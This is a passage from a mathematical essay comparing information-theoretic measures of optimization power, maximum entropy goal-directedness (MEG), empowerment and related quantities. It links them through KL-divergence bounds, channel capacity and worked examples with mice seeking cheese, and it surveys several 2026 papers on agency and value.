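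MEG still equals the rate when the situation varies, provided every situation offers the same opportunities. The mouse that finds the cheese on 80% of its trips faces the same choice whether the cheese is on the left or the right, so its MEG and the rate are both 0.28 bits per trip. By Cramér's theorem, Yudkowsky's measure per trip also approaches this value as the number of trips grows. For 1,000 trips with 800 successes, optimization power is 282.6 bits and accumulated MEG is about 278 bits.

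The inequality extends to several decisions in a row. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG by adding up log probabilities over decisions. Both policies face the same environment, so by the chain rule the relative entropy between their distributions over trajectories is the corresponding sum. Looking only at the final outcome cannot increase this relative entropy, by the data-processing inequality. A policy with expected utility c must therefore depart from random play by at least rate(c), however many decisions it makes.

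The rate is thus a lower bound on both MEG and optimization power, but either of those two can be the larger. A machine that always reaches box 7 has 2 bits of optimization power and 1.01 of MEG, while the two-button machine has 0.42 of optimization power and 0.5 of MEG.

### Hitting a target with some probability

Few systems succeed every time. Suppose an outcome falls in a target set A with probability a by default, and an agent raises this to r. If we pass both distributions through a procedure that reports only "hit" or "miss", they become two coins. By the data-processing inequality,

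KL(q||p) ≥ r log(r/a) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − a)).

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the agent leaves the relative probabilities of outcomes unchanged within the target and within the set of outcomes outside it. At r = 1 the right-hand side becomes −log a, Yudkowsky's measure of reaching the target. Van Erven and Harremoës use the same reduction to two coins in a proof of Pinsker's inequality.

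For a target with a default probability of 1/1024, the minimum in each direction is:

| Probability of success | Least KL(q‖p), bits | Least KL(p‖q), bits | Expected optimization power, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8.53 | 3.31 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 6.63 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | Infinite | 10 |

The last column assumes that the preference ordering has only two ranks, hit and miss. Under that assumption, the third column is Garrabrant's least-disturbance measure. It stays low until success becomes very reliable, because the default almost always misses and a process that misses half the time still gives misses a fairly high probability. KL(q||p) is high as soon as hits become common, because hits are very unlikely under the default.

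The inequality also limits the probability of success for a given relative entropy. For example, a tuned language model with a relative entropy of 2.65 bits from its reference can give a response that had a probability of 1/1024 under the reference at most 36% of the time. Best-of-16 selection has the same relative entropy but can raise that probability to at most 1.6%.

We can combine the two-coin inequality with the do-divergence theorem, which compares an agent with a blind copy that takes each action as often as the agent does. If the agent hits a target with probability r and its blind copy does so with probability a, the mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations must be at least the number of bits that the two-coin formula gives for r and a. For example, suppose a safe has 1,024 equally likely combinations and a thief opens it at the first attempt with probability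 0.9. A blind copy of the thief would succeed with probability 1/1,024, so the thief must have at least 8.53 bits of information about the combination, regardless of how the thief got it.

### Entropy removed and relative entropy

If U is the uniform distribution over n outcomes, any two distributions p and q satisfy

H(p) − H(q) = KL(q||U) − KL(p||U).

The log n terms in the two entropies cancel. When p is uniform, the last term is zero, so the entropy removed equals the relative entropy from the default. In that case it is also at least the rate for the expected utility the system achieves. The same equation holds for Rényi entropies and divergences of any order.

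Only a uniform reference distribution works for every p and q. Suppose p makes one outcome certain and q makes a different one certain. Both have zero entropy, so the left-hand side is zero. The right-hand side is zero only if the reference gives the two outcomes the same probability. This must hold for every pair of outcomes, so the reference must be uniform.

If the default is uneven, the difference between entropy removed and relative entropy has a simple form:

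H(p) − H(q) = KL(q||p) − (E_q[s] − E_p[s]),

where s(x) = −log p(x) is the default surprisal of an outcome. Removing entropy by making the usual outcome certain requires less relative entropy than making an unusual one certain. Suppose a bit is 0 with probability 0.8. Fixing it at either value removes 0.72 bits of entropy, but the relative entropy is 0.32 bits for 0 and 2.32 bits for 1. A device that simply flips the bit removes no entropy at all, yet its relative entropy from the default is 1.2 bits.

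Whether a default is uniform can depend on how we describe the outcomes. If a ball is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, the distribution over boxes is uniform, but if we record only whether the ball is in boxes 1–6 or boxes 7–8, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. A machine that always puts the ball in box 8 removes 3 bits of entropy under the first description and 0.81 bits under the second. The relative entropies are 3 and 2 bits, so the entropy reduction equals the relative entropy only under the first description. A continuous quantity has no uniform distribution over an unlimited range, so the equation needs an interval of finite length.

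### Capacity as the distance from the best default

The definition of empowerment mentions no default, but the minimax formula for channel capacity supplies one if we treat its reference distribution as a default. With P_a for the distribution of outcomes after action a, the formula is

capacity = min over p of the largest KL(P_a||p) for any action a.

To prove this for finitely many actions and outcomes, suppose the agent chooses each action with probability π(a), and let P̄ be the resulting mixture of outcomes. Expanding the logarithms gives

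Σ π(a) KL(P_a||p) = I(A;Y) + KL(P̄||p),

where I(A;Y) is the mutual information between action and outcome. The left-hand side is an average, so some action departs from p by at least I(A;Y). This is true for every choice of π, including the one that achieves capacity. Whatever the default, then, some action departs from it by at least the capacity.

It remains to find a default that no action departs from by more than the capacity, and the mixture P̄ at the capacity-achieving π is one. If some action departed from P̄ by more than that, choosing it slightly more often would increase the mutual information, which is already at its maximum.

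For example, an agent that can either stay where it is or try to move right, which fails half the time, has a capacity of 0.32 bits. Under the best default, it stays with probability 0.8 and moves with probability 0.2. The relative entropy to this default is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits for staying and ½ log₂(0.5/0.8) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.2) = 0.32 bits for trying to move, so both equal the capacity. Van Erven and Harremoës interpret such a default as the center of the possible distributions and the capacity as their radius.

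They extend the theorem to Rényi divergences of every order. One of their examples amounts to two buttons that each produce their own result half the time and the same failure otherwise. The ordinary capacity is 0.5 bits, and the best default gives each button's result probability 1/4 and the failure 1/2. At order infinity, the best default gives each of the three outcomes probability 1/3, and the capacity is 0.58 bits. *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) proves another generalization of the theorem for data compression. In that setting, the default corresponds to a single code, and capacity is the waste that the best such code cannot avoid.

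The minimum over defaults is essential because the relative entropy from a particular default can exceed the dial's capacity. Suppose that when nobody touches the dial, a ball stays in box 1 with probability 0.93 and ends up in each of the other seven boxes with probability 0.01. Setting the dial to box 8 then has a relative entropy of 6.64 bits from that default, although the dial's capacity is still 3 bits.

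Capacity also guarantees some optimization power, for a suitable preference ordering. Given a default p and an action a, rank outcomes by the ratio P_a(x)/p(x). Every outcome ranked at least as high as x has a default probability no greater than its probability under the action times p(x)/P_a(x). Adding these up shows that

optimization power of x ≥ log(P_a(x)/p(x)).

The average of the right-hand side over the action's results is KL(P_a||p). So for any default, an agent with 3 bits of empowerment has at least one action whose expected optimization power is 3 bits or more under some preference ordering, though that ordering may not match anyone's actual preferences.

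### The links and their conditions

In the table, p is the default distribution over outcomes and c is the expected utility achieved, or the average utility for repeated trials.

| Link | Conditions | Standard result behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power is the least KL(q‖p), and the least Rényi divergence, that guarantees an outcome as good | The set of such outcomes has positive default probability | Formula for a restricted distribution |
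| Optimization power ≥ rate(c) | The achieved outcome has utility c, and utilities respect the preference ordering | Chernoff bound |
| Optimization power per trial tends to rate(c) | Many independent trials, ranked by average utility | Cramér's theorem |
| Known-utility MEG = rate(c) | One decision, certain results, no varying situation; p comes from random action; performance no worse than chance | Duality for maximum entropy |
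| Known-utility MEG ≥ rate(c) | Any number of decisions; p comes from random action | Jensen's inequality for one decision, data processing for several |
| Hitting a target requires at least the relative entropy between two coins | None beyond the two probabilities of a hit | Data-processing inequality |
| Entropy removed = KL(q‖U) − KL(p‖U) | Finitely many outcomes and a uniform reference U | Definition of relative entropy |
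| Empowerment is the smallest, over defaults, of the largest relative entropy any action achieves | Finitely many actions and outcomes in the proof above | Redundancy-capacity theorem |

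## Where the measures disagree and which links are missing

The theorems connecting the measures rarely prove that two of them are equal, and an example with three mice shows how far apart their values can be. Each mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, turns left or right once, and gets the cheese if it turns toward it.

- The smelling mouse lives where the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and follows its nose to the cheese 80% of the time.
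- The left-turning mouse always turns left, in a corridor where the cheese is on the left 90% of the time.
- The random mouse could smell and reach the cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side, but turns at random.

The default is a mouse that turns at random and so gets the cheese half the time in either corridor. In the table, h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, and all values are in bits.

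| Measure | Smelling mouse | Left-turning mouse | Random mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected optimization power | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 |
| Least disturbance | ½ log₂(0.5/0.8) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.2) = 0.32 | ½ log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 | ½ log₂ 1 + ½ log₂ 1 = 0 |
| MEG, for the goal of getting cheese | 1 − h(0.8) = 0.28 | 1 − h(0.9) = 0.53 | 1 − h(0.5) = 0 |
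| Entropy removed from the result (cheese or no cheese) | 1 − h(0.8) = 0.28 | 1 − h(0.9) = 0.53 | 1 − h(0.5) = 0 |
| Relative entropy of the policy from random turning | 1 − h(0.8) = 0.28 | 1 − h(1) = 1 | 1 − h(0.5) = 0 |
| Mutual information between cheese and movement | 1 − h(0.8) = 0.28 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Capacity from movement to place reached | log₂ 2 = 1 | log₂ 2 = 1 | log₂ 2 = 1 |

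The table leaves out the measures that penalize complexity because these policies take only a few bits to describe, and a change of programming language could alter their scores by more than that.

The first four rows depend only on how often the mouse succeeds. If it succeeds with probability s, and s is at least 1/2, they are s, −½ log₂(4s(1 − s)), 1 − h(s) and 1 − h(s), so any one of them determines the others. This relies on there being only two outcomes, equally likely by default. With three outcomes, optimization power and least disturbance can rank two actions in opposite orders.

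Mutual information alone doesn't determine MEG, because the left-turning and random mice both have zero mutual information but different MEG. Capacity doesn't determine any of the other measures, because it is the same for all three mice while the other measures vary.

### A mouse that ignores the cheese

Known-utility MEG depends only on expected utility, so a mouse that turns left out of habit and succeeds 90% of the time has more MEG than a mouse that follows its sense of smell and succeeds 80% of the time.

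The figure of 0.53 bits also depends on the mouse being able to smell the cheese. If it can't, we have to remove the arrow from the cheese's position to the mouse's decision. Turning left every time is then the only optimal policy, and MEG rises to 1 bit even though the mouse behaves the same way.

If the cheese is on the left only half the time, the left-turning mouse's MEG falls to zero, while the smelling mouse's stays at 0.28 bits. In the corridor where the cheese is usually on the left, the smelling mouse still has about 0.1 bits of information about the cheese, but it succeeds only 80% of the time. It would succeed 90% of the time if it ignored the smell and always turned left.

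Mutual information can also be higher than MEG. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always finds it when it is on the right, but only 60% of the time when it is on the left, has 0.40 bits of mutual information and 0.28 bits of MEG. Neither measure shows whether the mouse is doing well or badly. If a mouse runs away from the cheese 80% of the time, both are 0.28 bits, while its expected optimization power is 0.2 bits and the signed version of least disturbance is −0.28 bits.

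### Capacity that goes unused

The random mouse has a full bit of capacity because capacity depends on what the mouse could do. Takahashi and Hayashi call empowerment a measure of possibility rather than actual reward. *Active Inference* (2026) borrows an example from the researcher Daniel Polani, in which a footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball in many directions but wants to send it in only one. *Active Inference* also distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. If a mouse wrongly believes that both passages lead to the same place, its subjective empowerment is zero.

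*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the most information an agent could convey from its current state, and effective empowerment is the amount that a particular set of skills does convey. In the paper's example, a hiker gains potential empowerment by climbing to a peak where many trails begin, and shows effective empowerment by walking down different trails on different occasions.

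Even if we replace capacity with the influence a mouse actually exerts, we still don't measure goal pursuit. Once we know where the cheese is, the random mouse's movements convey 1 bit about where it ends up, the smelling mouse's 0.72 bits, and the left-turning mouse's none. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that maximizing this kind of information requires randomness, which an agent pursuing a goal tends to avoid.

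We can state the conflict exactly when each of n actions leads to a different result. The capacity is then log n, and the information a policy conveys in a given situation is the entropy of its actions. The unused capacity is log n minus that entropy, which is the relative entropy of the policy from uniformly random action. For the three mice it is 0.28, 1 and 0 bits (fifth row of the table). MEG can never exceed the unused capacity, so a policy with one bit of MEG leaves at least one bit of capacity unused.

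### A positive score for random behavior

The random mouse has an expected optimization power of 0.5 bits because half of its trips end in the better of two outcomes. Subtracting the default's average optimization power gives the three mice 0.3, 0.4 and 0 bits, which seems to be a simple fix.

The correction fails when the default makes three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, equally likely. Always producing the middle outcome raises expected utility from about 2.33 to 3, but its corrected score is 0.58 − 0.72 = −0.14 bits.

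### The four tests

The standard information measures form a family because they are linked by exact formulas, inequalities that always hold, and rules for calculating the value of a whole from its parts, and because a set of axioms or a task singles out each measure.

| Measure | Exact formula | Inequality | Wholes and parts | Axioms or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | Least relative entropy that guarantees as good an outcome | At least the rate for the utility achieved | Gains add between definite outcomes | No axioms; gives the log of the average number of random tries needed |
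| Least disturbance | A least relative entropy by definition | No fixed order with the others | At most the sum over independent systems | Fastest rate of evidence that the default does worse |
| Known-utility MEG | Least relative entropy of a policy from random action | At least the rate, if no worse than chance | At most the sum over independent decisions | No axioms; gives average evidence against random action |
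| Entropy removed, mutual information | Both follow from relative entropy | Touchette-Lloyd theorem | Chain rule | Shannon's axioms and coding theorems |
| Capacity | Distance from the best default | Data-processing inequality | Adds over independent channels, but not over successive acts | Channel coding theorem |
| Complexity-charged scores | None to the measures above | One weak bound, derived below | None known | None known |

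Entropy reduction, mutual information and channel capacity do best because they are Shannon's quantities with the variables renamed, but none of them includes a goal.

### Combining successive acts

Relative entropy has a chain rule, but measures defined as a minimum relative entropy do not inherit it. When only total utility matters, minimizing can shift effort from one act to another.

For example, suppose a mouse makes two independent trips of equal value, and succeeds with probability 0.8 on one and 0.5 on the other. The trips have 0.28 and 0 bits of MEG when measured separately, but 0.13 bits when measured together, because the most random policy with the same total utility succeeds 65% of the time on each. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the separate values add up to 0.56 bits, but the joint value is zero. The joint value can never exceed the sum of the separate values, for the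 same reason as with the least disturbance.

MEG, as MacDermott and colleagues define it, sums log probabilities over decisions, but it isn't additive because a single rationality parameter has to fit all of them. Capacity isn't additive either, because different sequences of acts can lead to the same place. Entropy removed is additive because it is the difference between a starting score and a final one.

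Comparing an agent that makes one large change with one that makes a thousand small ones would require a rule for handling successive acts, including how much each act's utility counts toward the total.

### Axioms

MEG is not the only measure with the properties that MacDermott and colleagues prove for it. The square of MEG, divided by MEG's upper limit, has the same limits, does not depend on the scale or zero point of utility, and is zero when a system cannot affect the goal.

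The nearest thing to a set of Shannon-style axioms concerns a different quantity. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want to measure a person's power by the goals the person could attain. Let C(g) be the probability, possibly discounted for delay, that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it. Heitzig and Potham require, among other things, that power should not depend on the names of the goals, that unreachable goals should not count, and that the power in two independent games should add. They prove that, in bits, it must be

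I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

A person who can be sure of attaining any one of four goals has 2 bits. A further axiom, which favors reliable attainment, requires ζ > 1. With ζ = 2, the preferred value, a 50% chance at each of four goals is worth no more than one certain goal.

Heitzig and Potham also prove that their power measure is at least as large as empowerment if ζ = 1, the person chooses perfectly, and each result of a single choice is a goal. This inequality also follows from the Rényi version of capacity. At order infinity, the divergence of an action's results from a default is the log of the largest ratio between their probabilities. Let M(y) be the highest probability that any action gives to result y. The default that minimizes the largest divergence across actions is proportional to M, and the capacity of order infinity is log₂ Σ M(y), which equals Heitzig and Potham's power for ζ = 1.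 Empowerment is the capacity of order 1, and Rényi capacities never fall as the order rises, so power is at least as large as empowerment. However, Heitzig and Potham's reliability axiom rules out ζ = 1, the case in which their power equals the capacity of order infinity.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses different requirements. It requires a measure that needs no prior over rewards, distinguishes steering from luck, has a meaningful zero and one, and can show how much a person has lost. It rejects empowerment on the last requirement, because a loss of empowerment doesn't show what the person can still attain by their own standards.

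### The choice of default

The left-turning mouse has a different score under almost every default in use:

- Compared with a mouse that stays in the middle and never gets any cheese, its expected optimization power is infinite.
- Compared with a mouse that turns at random, its expected optimization power is 0.9 bits and its MEG is 0.53.
- Compared with a blind copy of itself, which takes the same actions equally often, its results have a relative entropy of zero.
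- Compared with the best policy that uses no observations, its relative entropy is also zero, since turning left is that policy.

Marklund and colleagues use a default of this last kind when they measure how far an agent departs from the best policies available without information about the true reward. Everitt and colleagues use a scale that runs from random performance to the best that the agent's abilities allow. The left-turning mouse scores 1, the maximum, if it cannot smell, and (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8 if it could have found the cheese every time.

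*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a similar name, "optimizing power", for a different quantity, the strength of an exponential tilt toward better outcomes. This is β in the maximum entropy formulas. For the smelling mouse, β is 0.69 if the utilities are 1 and −1. Doubling them to 2 and −2 halves β to 0.35 but leaves optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense at 0.8 bits.

A measure's value depends on the whole default distribution, so changing the default does not simply rescale the value by a constant, as converting bits to nats does. No theorem selects one default for all the measures, and the right choice depends on the question. The random mouse is suitable for measuring how much a policy achieves, and the blind copy for measuring how much the policy's observations contribute.

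### Scores that charge for complexity

The first term in Kosoy's score is a surprisal, the negative log of the probability that a randomly generated program does at least as well as the agent. The Chernoff bound applies to this term, as it does under any default, but the resulting rate is specific to a default that favors short programs. MEG and the other measures do not use that default.

We can derive one bound from a standard property of the universal prior. If a program of k bits describes another distribution, the universal prior gives every string at least about 2^(−k) times the probability that the other distribution gives it. If policies are written as finite tables and the other distribution fills in the tables by tossing coins, the surprisal in Kosoy's score is at most about k bits higher than under coin tossing, and k is small because coin tossing is easy to describe. A high score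 with complexity taken into account therefore guarantees a high score without it.

The converse fails badly: ten million identical digits have a huge score under coin tossing but a small one under the universal prior. The bound also doesn't help to interpret the amount subtracted for the goal's complexity, which has no counterpart in the other measures. A more useful theorem would show when a score with this amount subtracted comes close to MEG for an unknown goal, perhaps for long records and simple goals, but no one appears to have proved one.

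### General theories proposed in 2026

Several papers from 2026 offer general theories of value, agency or control in terms of information. The closest in form to Shannon's is by Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, which defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a resource into progress toward its goal. Suppose the agent repeatedly divides its resource among bets on the state of the world. If q gives the true probabilities, p the agent's beliefs and r the probabilities implied by the odds, its resource grows at the rate

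KL(q||r) − KL(q||p).

Observing a signal before betting can raise the growth rate by at most the mutual information between signal and world.

This helps to explain why the measures disagree about the mice. Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on whether the cheese is on the left or the right. Knowing that it is on the left 90% of the time lets the gambler's money grow by 0.53 bits per bet without any observation. If both sides are equally likely, a nose that is right 80% of the time allows a growth rate of 0.28 bits per bet. MEG equals the total advantage in both examples, while mutual information equals only the part that comes from observation. If the gambler trusts the same nose as if it were right 99% of the time, the growth rate falls to −0.34 bits per bet.

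Qian acknowledges that the core of the theory generalizes John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling, and that Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved the bound on side information in 1988. The theory recovers relative entropy and mutual information but does not derive optimization power, MEG or empowerment. In tests on language models, growth on new items rose almost one for one with mutual information, with a slope of 0.953 across four types of task. This is partly expected, because the formula makes the two equal whenever the calibration learned on some items carries over to others.

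*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) derives empowerment in deterministic worlds as the log of the number of reachable results, but argues against merging it with other aims. Csaky proves that an agent can identify a hidden state perfectly with no empowerment, or have any amount of empowerment without learning anything. An agent can also predict a result perfectly by overwriting it. In one benchmark, an agent that maximizes empowerment sets eight irrelevant switches and then must guess four hidden bits, so it succeeds 6% of the time.

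Csaky also gives a condition for using one measure in place of another. Both measures are scaled from 0 to 1, and one is subtracted from the other for every available option. The option that scores highest on one measure then falls below the best score on the other by at most the gap between the largest and smallest differences. For the three mice, MEG minus mutual information ranges from 0 to 0.53, so the limit is 0.53. The left-turning mouse has the highest MEG, and its mutual information is 0.28 bits below the maximum. A small difference for the chosen option is not enough, because the condition applies to all the options.

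Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a ratio with no goal in it. For a state S, an action A and a next state S′, it is

P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)).

P cannot exceed 1/2 in any classical system. If the next state includes the positions of both mouse and cheese, we can calculate that P is 0.46 for the smelling mouse and 0.5 for the other two. For a mouse that always follows its nose to the cheese, when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, P is only 0.33 because the mouse's movement repeats information already in the cheese's position.

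Hafez and colleagues state that P must be below 1/2 for any system with agency, but the random mouse reaches 1/2 even though it chooses its actions and they affect the result. The mouse does not count as an agent under their definition, which also requires that the uncertainty about the next state differ from the uncertainty about its causes. P can equal 1/2 only if both uncertainties are zero, so this requirement keeps P below 1/2. The ratio recovers none of the measures of steering, but it may still be useful for monitoring. In 168 trials with simulated robots, monitoring P and related quantities detected 89% of disturbances, while monitoring the robots' reward detected 44%.

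Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment sets a minimum on how well an agent can adapt to an unknown reward, provided that the world has finitely many states and the reward is equally likely to point in any direction. If the reward lacks this symmetry or the states are continuous, an agent can have high empowerment but almost no ability to adapt.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add a bound that holds even when goals overlap. Suppose a person has one of N equally likely goals and attains it with probability s, while a typical course of events satisfies K of the N goals. An observer then learns at least D bits about the goal, where D is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and K/N. With ten goals, s = 0.7 and K = 2, D is 0.84. The same formula gives the minimum relative entropy needed to raise the chance of hitting a target, so it connects success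 rates, steering and information about goals. Both s and K can come from records of how people use a system.

### One family or several concepts

Disagreement alone does not show that the measures are flawed. Rényi entropies of different orders give different values for an uneven coin, and they can even rank distributions differently. A fair coin has 1 bit at every order, while a distribution with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has 2 bits at order 0 and 0.51 at order infinity.

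The Rényi entropies of every order are equal for a uniform distribution. Similarly, if a mouse always finds the cheese by smell and both sides are equally likely, every measure of steering in the opening table is 1 bit except least disturbance, which is infinite. The others differ only when the mouse makes mistakes, relies on habit, or leaves its options unused. This supports treating them as several legitimate quantities for answering different questions.

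The case against a single concept starts with the different inputs the measures require. A Rényi entropy needs one distribution and an order. Capacity needs a set of possible actions but no goal or behavior, mutual information needs behavior but no goal, and MEG needs both a goal and a list of variables. Measures with different inputs can still belong to one theory, as entropy and capacity do in Shannon's. But the theories of steering do not determine which default or variables to use. Rajcic and Søgaard argue from the dependence on these choices that goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder.

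In practice, the measures overlap but are not interchangeable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared how empowerment and information about a goal rank states in random environments, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation averaged 0.86 with three goals and four actions, and 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions. Every result in these environments was a possible goal, so they contained no useless switches that could have driven the rankings further apart.

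Comparing MEG with the entropy measures is convincing when the goal, variables and default are fixed. The left-turning mouse's 0.53 bits of MEG and zero bits of mutual information are then both correct, and the difference shows that the mouse succeeds by habit. The comparison is unreliable when two researchers use different defaults, because a higher score may only reflect a default that was easier to beat.
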